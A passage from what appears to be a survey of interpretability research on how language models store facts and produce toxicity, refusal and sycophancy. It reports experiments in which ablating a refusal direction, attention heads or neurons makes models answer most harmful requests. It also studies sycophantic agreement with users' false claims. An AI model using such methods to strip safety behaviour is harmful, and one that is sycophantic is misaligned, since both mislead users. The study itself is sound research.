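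Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in the subject's name and output stored information about it, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the position where the model predicts the answer.

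*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma 2-2B and found that the difference between disabling MLPs and disabling attention at the subject token was largest in layers 3 to 10. The MLP part of the experiment restored ten consecutive layers at a time, so it can locate a region of the network but not a particular layer.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts with a method called ROME. It treats the layer's output weights, the matrix $W$ whose columns are the value vectors, as a memory that turns a pattern of firing $k$ into an output $Wk$. Here the "key" is the firing of all the layer's neurons at once, not the input weights of one neuron. To store a new fact, they measured the firing pattern $k_*$ that the subject produces, and used optimisation to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. They then changed the weights to

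$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how neurons in the layer tend to fire together on ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the subject now produces the new output. For any other firing pattern $k'$, the output moves by a fraction $s$ of the same change:

$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

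How far an edit spreads to another subject depends on how much that subject's firing pattern overlaps with the first one. If the overlap $s$ is 0.05, the layer's output for the other subject moves by only 5 per cent of the edit.

The table compares ROME with two alternatives on 7,500 false facts that the researchers tried to insert into GPT-2 XL. The middle columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

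| Method | New answer preferred, % | Same, reworded prompt, % | True answer kept for similar subjects, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Ordinary finetuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Facts come close to meeting all three conditions. The firing pattern is selective, since editing a fact about one subject hardly changed the model's answers about similar subjects. The new output carries the content, since the edit held when prompts were reworded and when the model wrote freely. For example, after an edit placing the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. The edit replaced the old answer without much other damage, although human raters found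 the edited model's writing a little less fluent.

The same table is evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in a handful of neurons. Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method, selects individual neurons by their estimated influence on an answer and rewrites their output weights. On this test it barely changed the model's answers, whereas rewriting the response to a pattern across the whole layer worked.

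### What a successful edit can prove

Critics mainly dispute the inference that a fact is stored where it can be edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing does not predict where edits succeed, so ROME's success in a layer can't show that the layer held the original fact. ROME also optimises its new output for the desired answer, so its success shows only that writing to that layer can control the answer, as steering can.

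Meng and colleagues report that tracing and editing agree. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. On reworded prompts, they worked best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. But the two methods can agree on average over many facts even when tracing doesn't predict where a particular fact is best edited.

Supporters also cite Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, in which case edits should succeed in many layers. This conjecture makes the account consistent with such edits but less specific, because a successful edit in one layer then shows only that the layer can store the fact. The evidence that the unedited model used its MLP layers comes from tracing alone.

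It is also unclear whether these entries hold knowledge. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would revise both. The model seems to have stored a link from a subject to the words likely to follow it, which is less than most people mean by knowing a fact.

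This objection weakens the memory account of dispositions less than the memory account of facts, because a link from a kind of request to the opening words of a refusal would be a large part of a disposition to refuse. The harder problem is whether any entry has a key broad enough to match the many requests a model refuses.

### Toxic values that outlast training

Toxicity is the best-studied intermediate case between facts and dispositions. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on about half a million online comments to recognise toxic text from the activations of GPT-2 medium. The classifier's weights give a direction for toxicity. Among the value vectors pointing the same way, the researchers found several that raise the probability of insults and swear words, including "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" for one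 vector and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" for another.

Subtracting one of these vectors from the residual stream in the last layer reduced the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the classifier's direction instead reduced it to 0.245. The values carry toxic content, but subtracting a vector on every input is again a form of steering, and it doesn't show how deleting the neuron itself would affect the model.

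Lee and colleagues next trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that raises the probability of preferred continuations relative to rejected ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training, and the model's other weights barely changed either. But the toxic neurons fired less, because small changes spread over many value vectors in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from their keys. Since the toxic values were still there, Lee and colleagues could restore the old behaviour without retraining.

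This result partly supports the memory account. The base model seems to have stored toxic vocabulary in particular values, but post-training added a tendency to avoid such language without storing it as a new entry or erasing old ones.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, asked how much of the reduction comes from toxic neurons activating less. They took four models before DPO and set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in toxic neurons explain the effect, this change should reduce toxicity nearly as much as DPO does.

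| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose values favour toxic words | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 2.0% (7) | 0.4% (3) | 0.6% (14) |
| The 256 most aligned with toxicity | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The percentages are shares of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In the newer models, neurons with recognisably toxic value vectors account for almost none of that reduction. GPT-2 medium, the only model that Lee and colleagues studied, is the most favourable case for the MLP account.

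The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction and the others wrote more, leaving a modest net reduction. Many of the neurons that wrote less have values that point away from toxicity. Others are nearly inactive, and each contributes a tiny amount through the slightly negative activations that these models' smooth activation functions allow. Patching all the neurons that wrote less reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

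That last result follows partly from the design, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons that contributed to the reduction in toxicity and left out those that opposed it. In a better test, they tried to imitate DPO without using information from the trained model. They lowered the activations of neurons that write towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that write away from it, changing 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each. This reduced the toxicity score at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though their continuations matched real Wikipedia text somewhat less closely.

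These experiments support the memory account's emphasis on MLPs better than its claim that individual keys and values store dispositions. Patching only MLP activations was enough to reproduce the training effect. But the effect depended on many neurons each writing a little along one direction, much as the direction account would predict. Yang and colleagues measured what training changed, not how the original behaviour arose, so the base model's toxic outputs may still come mainly from a few strongly toxic values.

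### Twenty thousand safety neurons

Toxicity is a narrow behavior to study, since a list of offensive words captures much of it. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied safety training in general. They first trained Llama 2-7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them less harmful. They ranked every MLP neuron by how much its activation on the tokens of generated answers changed between the two stages.

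To test the top neurons, they copied those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the instruction-tuned model as it wrote an answer, updating them at every new token. Copying about 20,000 neurons made the answers nearly as safe as those of the safety-trained model. That is 5.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma. Copying the same number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of top neurons that overlapped by over 95 per cent.

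Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90 per cent of the trained model's safety. They seem to be comparing final safety scores (lower is safer), which overstates the effect of patching because the instruction-tuned models already scored fairly well on some tests. The table instead shows the improvement from patching as a fraction of the improvement from training.

| Model and test | Before safety training | 20,000 neurons patched | After safety training | Share of gain recovered |
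|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama 2-7B, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma 7B, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma 7B, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

Even on this stricter measure, about one neuron in twenty accounts for most of the gain, and the effect also appears on sets of harmful requests that the researchers did not use to find the neurons. This is the strongest evidence so far that a limited set of MLP neurons can produce a broad disposition.

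The experiment is much weaker evidence that safety training normally takes effect in the MLP layers. Chen and colleagues used a training method that only rescales the activations of MLP neurons. Attention weights could not change, so the experiment could not have found a disposition there. They chose this method so that each neuron would keep its meaning, and they acknowledge that ordinary post-training, which usually changes all the weights, might behave differently.

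Rescaling a neuron's activation has the same effect on the stream as lengthening or shortening its value vector. The keys didn't change, and each value vector kept its direction. The models became much safer despite this restriction, so a model can acquire a new disposition by using its existing entries in different proportions.

The safety neurons fit the retrieval account poorly. Chen and colleagues selected them because they changed during training, which doesn't show whether their keys respond selectively to harmful requests. Their values don't obviously encode safety content either. The researchers listed the words that the top neurons promote and found food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety. Such a list can miss a value that acts through later layers, but then a later component would be supplying the refusal.

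The evidence so far suggests that the safety neurons also fail the test of specific loss, because removing them would probably damage helpfulness along with safety. When Chen and colleagues trained the models for helpfulness instead of safety, many of the same neurons changed most. They then copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained models into the safety-trained models, which became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect.

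### Could the entry be spread across a layer?

A supporter of the memory account can object that facts don't meet this standard either. Rewriting single neurons did not work for facts, and ROME succeeded only by treating the whole layer's firing pattern as the key. Perhaps harmful requests also produce a shared pattern across many neurons, none of which looks meaningful alone, and the layer's weights turn this pattern into an output that makes refusal more likely.

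A fact about the Space Needle can be edited with little effect on other subjects because its firing pattern overlaps little with theirs, which keeps $s$ in ROME's formula close to zero. For a disposition such as refusal, $s$ would have to be large between a request about poison and one about tax fraud, and small between either of them and a request for a soup recipe. Then an edit fitted on a few harmful requests would change how the model responds to most other harmful requests.

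Such an entry is possible and would satisfy all three conditions. But its key is broad, and works only if earlier components have already separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The entry would also be one of the components that write the refusal direction.

If the entries are instead narrow and overlap only slightly, an edit fitted on poison requests should leave refusals about tax fraud mostly intact. Patching safety neurons can't show which possibility is right, because patching 20,000 of them at once would restore safety either way. Smaller sets of neurons, which researchers have linked to refusal wording, sycophancy and personality traits, allow a more precise test.

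## Which components write refusal

Measuring how much each component writes along a refusal direction tests whether the signal comes from many attention and MLP layers or mostly from a limited set of MLP neurons. Four studies from 2026 took this measurement, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that attention contributes more, and others that late MLP layers do.

### Splitting a projection into writes

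The projection on a refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is the sum of every component's write along it, and each MLP layer's write splits further into one term per neuron. If neuron $i$ has value vector $v_i$ and fires with strength $g_i$, its layer's output $m$ satisfies

$$m \cdot \hat{r} = \sum_i g_i \,(v_i \cdot \hat{r}).$$

Only the firing strength $g_i$ changes from prompt to prompt.

The table gives invented numbers, for illustration only, for a two-layer model that refuses when the total exceeds 4. The embedding contributes nothing here.

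| Component | Write, harmful prompt | Write, harmless prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The 2.5 that the last MLP writes on the harmful prompt might come from two neurons. Neuron D's value vector has a projection of 0.5, and the neuron fires at 4, so it writes 2.0. Neuron E's value vector points slightly away from refusal, with a projection of −0.25. Its activation is −2, which a gated MLP allows, so it writes 0.5. The same layer might also contain a neuron whose value vector has a projection of 0.8 but that writes nothing because it doesn't fire. Value vectors alone therefore don't show which neurons matter.

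The MLPs write 4.5 of the 8.0 on the harmful prompt, or 56 per cent, but only 1.5 of the 5.0 difference between the two prompts, or 30 per cent. A study could correctly report either figure as "the MLP share".

The choice also affects the results of ablation. If the other components keep writing the same amounts, removing both MLP writes leaves 3.5 on the harmful prompt and the model stops refusing. Removing both attention writes leaves 4.5 and the model still refuses, although attention accounts for most of the difference between the two prompts. In a real model the other components' writes would change, since MLP layers read what attention has written, and the experiments below have to account for this.

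### A refusal direction in the middle layers

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* looks for the components that build a difference-in-means direction in four models. For each model, the researchers chose the layer at which ablating the direction from the stream removed the most refusals. They then tried to match this effect by ablating the direction only from the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers earlier in the network, before those outputs joined the stream. They counted a success when the model answered a harmful request and a safety classifier judged the answer harmful. Starting with all of these components, they repeatedly dropped the least useful one, stopping when dropping another would have lost too many successes.

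| Model | Layer of the direction | Attention layers kept | MLP layers kept | Share of earlier components | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 13 | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 17 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |

Attention layers make the largest single contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but the selected sets contain 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers. The worked example shows how this can happen, and the projections in the paper are consistent with it. The MLP layers generally write towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention layers write towards refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones their projections are close to zero or point against refusal. Ablation has to remove both the steady MLP writes and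 the selective attention writes, so a search based on ablation selects many MLP layers.

The researchers' description of these mechanisms as sparse is fair when the unit is a whole layer. But each MLP layer in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons, so the model's seven selected MLP layers contain about 68,000, and the memory account needs something much more specific. The selected components also add up to only 50 to 63 per cent of the direction. Many excluded components each write a little of the rest.

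The search does not identify a unique set of components. At the start, leaving any single component out of the ablation made almost no difference. When several components were equally dispensable, the researchers broke the tie at random and repeated the search. Between 8 and 12 components appeared in every run, while others varied with little effect on the results. Ablating only the excluded components gave success rates of 2 per cent in Gemma and 3 per cent in Phi, but 18 per cent in Mistral and 35 per cent in Qwen. The excluded components in Mistral and Qwen therefore also carry a usable part of the signal.

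These results favour the direction account, since several attention and MLP layers at different depths contribute to refusal and no single one is indispensable. But in the same experiments, ablating the direction once, at the input to a well-chosen middle layer, was enough to suppress refusal. The paper's figures imply that the models then gave harmful answers to roughly 85 to 96 per cent of the test requests. This undermines a popular argument for the direction account, that many components must write the direction because it has to be ablated at every layer. Later layers didn't restore refusal, so they seem to depend on the signal from the middle layers rather than detecting harm again.

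### Sixty-seven attention heads

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* breaks attention down into individual heads, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2 with published checkpoints from earlier in training. At the last formatting token before the model's reply, MLP layers write 38 per cent of the refusal signal in OLMo and 30 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B, and attention writes most of it in both models.

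Attention's contribution to refusal is spread across many heads. When the heads in OLMo are scored by how specifically they write refusal, the top head accounts for 11.7 per cent of the total score, the top ten for 45 per cent, and the top 67 for 80 per cent. These are shares of the attention heads' total score, not of the whole refusal signal. None of the top ten simply copies a representation of harm to the final token.

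OLMo is not ideal for this purpose because it rarely refuses. On a series of requests with increasingly harmful intent, it refused only about 17 per cent at the most harmful level. The head-by-head breakdown may differ in a model that refuses reliably, although the writing of refusal is also spread across many components in Llama, which refused nine of ten harmful requests in the baseline test.

The same paper tests what these heads respond to by patching activations between similar requests with opposite moral verdicts, using 42 pairs and only a few directions that represent moral content. Patching one direction reproduced 5 per cent of the full patch's effect on OLMo's moral judgement, and this share rose to 66 per cent with 16 directions. For refusal, the share reached 27 per cent with three directions, then stayed at 22 to 24 per cent as more were added. Patching along a single harm direction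 reproduced 33 per cent. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to respond to a fairly simple sign of harm and to little else in the model's moral representations, though this conclusion is tentative because the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero.

In Llama, by contrast, the moral directions at a comparable depth accounted for 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction accounted for only 59 per cent of the effect on refusal. In both models, the signal is more general than a mention of one poison or one crime, so any MLP neurons that read it must have broad keys.

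### Late MLP layers and refusal words

The case for MLP layers is stronger when the target is the model's next word. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They treated the stream $x$ at each depth as if it were the final state, calculated the score $z_w(x)$ it would give each word $w$, and compared refusal words $R$ with compliance words $C$:

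$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{w \in R} e^{z_w(x)} - \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{z_w(x)}.$$

A component's refusal writing is the change in this quantity when the component's output is added to the residual stream. Its score is the average change on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones, so a component that promotes "sorry" equally on every prompt scores zero.

By this measure, MLP layers write more refusal than attention layers in all 18 instruction-tuned models, and the largest MLP writes come near the end of the network. To check whether this result depended on their word list, Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis in three models with three other lists, two of them drawn from the models' own responses. MLP layers wrote more than attention layers in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list, and the two were nearly equal in the other, Qwen3-8B with one of the longer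 lists.

Classifiers trained on attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than classifiers trained on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Adding an attention output to the residual stream made the two groups of prompts easier to separate, while adding an MLP output did not. Weng and colleagues conclude that attention detects harm and later MLP layers turn that detection into refusal.

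### Restoring the MLP outputs

That conclusion implies that attention affects refusal mostly through later MLP layers. Weng and colleagues tested this with 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each pair, they ran the harmless prompt but replaced the outputs of selected attention layers with those from the harmful prompt, which pushed the model towards refusing. They then repeated the run while holding selected later MLP layers at their original outputs for the harmless prompt. If attention acts through those MLPs, restoring their outputs should block this effect.

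| Model | Refusals per 100 harmless prompts: unaltered / attention patched / MLPs also restored | Push blocked by the selected MLPs | Push blocked by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11 / 24 / 14 | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 / 39 / 14 | 65% | 30% |
| Gemma 4-12B | 14 / 58 / 16 | 82% | 74% |

The last two columns measure the shift in preference between refusal and compliance words. On 50 pairs of prompts that the researchers hadn't used to choose the layers, holding MLPs at their original outputs blocked 27, 79 and 83 per cent of this shift in the three models. Doing the same to attention layers at the same depths worked much less well, blocking 19 per cent of the shift in Gemma and increasing it in the other two.

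This is good causal evidence that MLP layers turn an earlier signal into a preference for refusing, at least in these models. The finding doesn't hold in Qwen3.5-9B, where restoring the selected MLPs blocked only 11 to 19 per cent of the effect, and patching attention had barely changed the model's behaviour to begin with.

In Gemma, restoring four later MLP layers picked at random blocked nearly as much of the effect of attention as restoring the selected ones. This is a problem for the memory account because it suggests that the conversion happens in many MLP layers rather than in a few particular entries. The Qwen3-8B result also qualifies the emphasis on the end of the network. The random set there happened to be three of the last four layers, and restoring them blocked only 30 per cent of the effect. The last MLPs may make the largest writes towards refusal words, but most of the effect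 of attention had already passed through earlier MLPs.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies measure what components write against different targets. A difference-in-means direction from the middle of a network captures whatever separates harmful from harmless prompts at that depth. It need not point towards the word "sorry", which the model won't produce until many layers later. Weng and colleagues measure the preference for refusal words, so they credit a component only when its output changes that preference directly.

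Suppose an attention head at layer 12 writes a vector that marks the request as harmful, and an MLP neuron at layer 30 reads this vector and writes one that favours "sorry". Measuring what each component writes along a direction at layer 15 would attribute refusal entirely to the head, because the neuron writes only after that layer. Measuring how much each component's output directly favours refusal words would attribute it entirely to the neuron, because the head affects those words only through the neuron. Patching would show that refusal depends on both components.

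The 38 per cent MLP share in OLMo belongs with the middle-layer results, since the paper takes its refusal direction from layer 16 of 32. Attention writes most of the direction there, which is consistent with MLPs writing most of it near the output of other models. Averaging the two results would be a mistake, as would quoting either as the share of refusal that MLPs supply.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

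The final preference for refusal words can also be split neuron by neuron. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, took the direction $d$ from the average output vector for words such as "Sure" to the average for words such as "Sorry". They ran the model on a harmful prompt and on an altered version that weakened its tendency to refuse, and scored each MLP neuron by

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot d)\,(g_i^{\text{altered}} - g_i^{\text{original}}).$$

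A neuron scores highly only if its value vector affects the choice between the two kinds of word and its activation changes between the two prompts. Computing the score takes only two runs of the model per prompt, but a high score doesn't prove that a neuron matters, so Liu and colleagues tested the top neurons by ablating and patching them.

In Qwen3-4B, the researchers found 50 neurons important for refusal out of 350,208, all in layers 29 to 35 of 36. Ablating these neurons reduced the preference for refusal words by 57 per cent on 200 harmful requests not used to find them. Ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect. Returns diminished quickly, with a 40 per cent reduction from ablating 20 neurons and a 71 per cent reduction from ablating 200. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

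Of the 50 neurons, 22 have value vectors that favour refusal words and 28 have ones that favour compliance words. Liu and colleagues describe the 28 as suppressing compliance. Neurons in a gated MLP can do this through negative activations, as neuron E does in the worked example.

The effect on the model's written responses was more limited. Ablating the 50 neurons changed the format of 80 per cent of responses to 520 harmful requests. In 57 per cent of cases, the model replaced a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the plan was illegal or unethical and a discussion of the consequences. Another 18 per cent became vague or hedged. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. Ablating 500 neurons did not eliminate these warnings.

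So these neurons mostly control how Qwen3-4B words a refusal, while something else determines whether it will help. However, the model refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, and the same ablation reportedly turned 12 of those refusals into compliance. That count is based on the first 60 tokens of each response and may treat an opening warning as compliance, but the paper doesn't reconcile it with the larger test. The larger test is stronger evidence because most of its prompts weren't used to choose the neurons.

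*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* also covers Qwen3-4B, so the two studies can be compared directly. One ablation of a direction at layer 19 made the model answer about 94 per cent of harmful requests, whereas ablating 50 neurons after layer 28 made it answer less than 1 per cent. The studies used different prompts and ways of classifying responses, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. In this model, the decision to refuse depends on a signal that many components have written by the middle of the network, and a small group of late neurons helps to phrase the refusal in standard wording.

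The 50 neurons are the closest match so far to stored entries for refusal. Unlike the safety neurons, which promote food words and closing brackets, they act directly on the choice between refusing and agreeing, and they fire differently on harmful prompts. They seem to store a customary opening for refusals, so removing them takes away that wording but leaves most of the disposition to refuse.

Some entries also seem to be narrower. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search using only prompts about suicide, two-thirds of the top 50 neurons were the same, but the most important neuron for general refusal was missing. Ablating the general set made the model refuse more clearly on 7 of 17 suicide prompts to which it had given unclear answers. The sample is small, but the result suggests that late neurons can adjust the wording for one subject without controlling refusal as a whole.

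### Differences between model families

The 50-neuron result depends heavily on the model. Ablating the top 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusal words by 61 per cent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 per cent in Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B, and not at all in Gemma 2-9B. Ablation also failed in Gemma 4. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure in Gemma 2 to an extra normalisation step, which rescales each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream. Their layer-by-layer analysis suggests that neurons in earlier layers of that model write towards refusal, but that attention cancels their contribution before the end of the network.

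They also propose predicting where ablation will work from the ratio of the last MLP layer's write to the residual stream it is added to, both measured along $d$. Across 13 models, this ratio explains 81 per cent of the variation in the effect of ablation on refusal. It can still predict poorly for individual models. Ablation had the same effect in Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B, although their ratios are 0.62 and 0.20.

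Attention can be the better target in other models. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on Llama 2 in which ablating a single attention head raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 64 per cent. On Llama 3.1-8B, ranking neurons by gradients found more effective sets than perturbation probing did. Any claim that refusal is in the MLPs or in attention should therefore specify the model.

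Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, so the arithmetic above still applies, but experts that don't receive a token write nothing for it. In principle, this could confine refusal to a few experts.

There is little evidence about which experts write the refusal direction in mixture-of-experts models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* includes one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, and finds that its refusal direction resembles a harm direction (cosine similarity 0.49 during the chain of thought) more than other moral content (0.13). This result is correlational and doesn't identify the experts that write the direction.

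Refusal in GPT-OSS can depend heavily on earlier text. When the researchers supplied the start of a chain of thought arguing that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases tested. Supplying reasoning that excused a harmful request reversed 6 of 10 refusals. Attention has to carry the content of this reasoning to the token where the answer begins, whatever the experts contribute.

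Weng and colleagues found matching timing in six Qwen models that can reason before answering. Harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote little towards refusal until just before the first word of the answer, when their contribution jumped. The jump also occurred with reasoning switched off. This is consistent with a late MLP contribution that prepares the next word. A study that measured only the end of the prompt could easily miss it.

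### What post-training changes

Post-training strengthens refusal writing much more than it improves the detection of harm. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, classifiers could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training did not consistently improve this. MLP refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, while attention writing rose in 12. The MLP writes also became more consistent, with writes against refusal falling from 78 per cent of those towards it to 32 per cent.

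The increase was specific to refusal words. Weng and colleagues compared the refusal words with 16 matched sets of other words. The base models' MLPs wrote 1.1 times as much towards refusal words as towards the matched sets, and post-training raised this ratio to 4.2.

The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23 per cent of positive MLP refusal writing in the base models and 64 per cent in the instruction-tuned ones. Post-training reliably strengthens MLP writing, but the shift towards the last layers may depend on the chat format, which only the tuned models received. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same text and measured at the same token, MLP writing still rose in all six pairs, but the last quarter's share rose in only two. In Gemma 4-12B, that share fell from 20 to 15 per cent, while total MLP writing went from slightly opposing refusal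 to strongly promoting it.

The refusal direction itself also seems largely new, although the evidence comes only from OLMo-3-7B. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model has a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction after post-training. Comparable random directions rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model has a weak precursor. Noise can't explain the low similarity, since estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so the precursor wasn't gradually turning into the refusal direction before post-training began.

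An MLP can write more strongly after training even if its weights haven't changed. Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training and found that every change above their threshold was in the attention layers, and none was in the 50 neurons they had identified. They think post-training changed what attention sends to these existing neurons, so the neurons fired differently even though their keys and values stayed much the same.

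This resembles the toxicity result, where DPO left the toxic value vectors nearly intact and moved the residual stream away from their keys. The safety-neuron experiments show that training only the MLPs can create the disposition, but ordinary post-training may work mainly through attention.

However, the comparison covers only one model, and a threshold for individual weights will miss changes that are small in each neuron but large in total, like those in the toxicity experiments. Determining which components write refusal would require transplanting the attention changes and the MLP changes into the base model separately and measuring how much refusal each produces.

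## Which components carry sycophancy

Since only attention heads move information between tokens, they must carry a user's opinion to the token where the answer begins. But a model also needs this information to disagree with the user, so the heads that carry the opinion may not cause the sycophancy.

### Forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy includes adopting a user's wrong answer, abandoning a correct answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", and flattering the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, fitted difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, praise and genuine agreement, in which the model echoes a true claim. They used simple arithmetic and factual claims, and kept only items the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim.

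In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, at about 0.07. The praise direction's cosine similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Steering with the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in genuine agreement and praise averaged 1.0 point. Praise was less cleanly separable in Llama 3.1-8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

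Sycophantic and genuine agreement read the same and differ only in whether the claim is true. Their separation in later layers may therefore partly reflect how the model represents truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not rule this out.

Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions can have different directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the direction for giving way on a verifiable fact with the direction for endorsing the user's opinion after first taking a neutral position. Their cosine similarity was 0.84 in Gemma 3-12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by only 19. So Gemma may have a fairly general direction for agreeing with users, while Llama may have separate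 ones.

The experiments on individual components mostly concern factual answers, and they say little about praise.

### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a stated opinion through three models using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt asks a four-choice science question. The deceptive prompt adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The label-swapped prompt has no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. Both altered prompts change the model's answer, for example from D to B, but the new answer is wrong only with the deceptive prompt.

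They patched the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time. If $\Delta$ is the score of the original answer letter minus that of the new one, the share of the change that a patch reverses is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}.$$

For example, if the plain run gives 4, the deceptive run −2 and the patched run 1, the patch has reversed half the change.

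In Llama 3.1-8B, patching in activations from the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on, which is where the model seems to start retrieving its answer. Patching in activations from the deceptive run began to have an effect around layer 12. The user's opinion is therefore already in the last token's residual stream several layers before the model retrieves an answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had earlier shown that swapping whole activations in late layers could induce or suppress sycophancy, but this method could not distinguish the point where the opinion arrives from the point where the model chooses an answer, or the effects of attention heads from those of MLPs.

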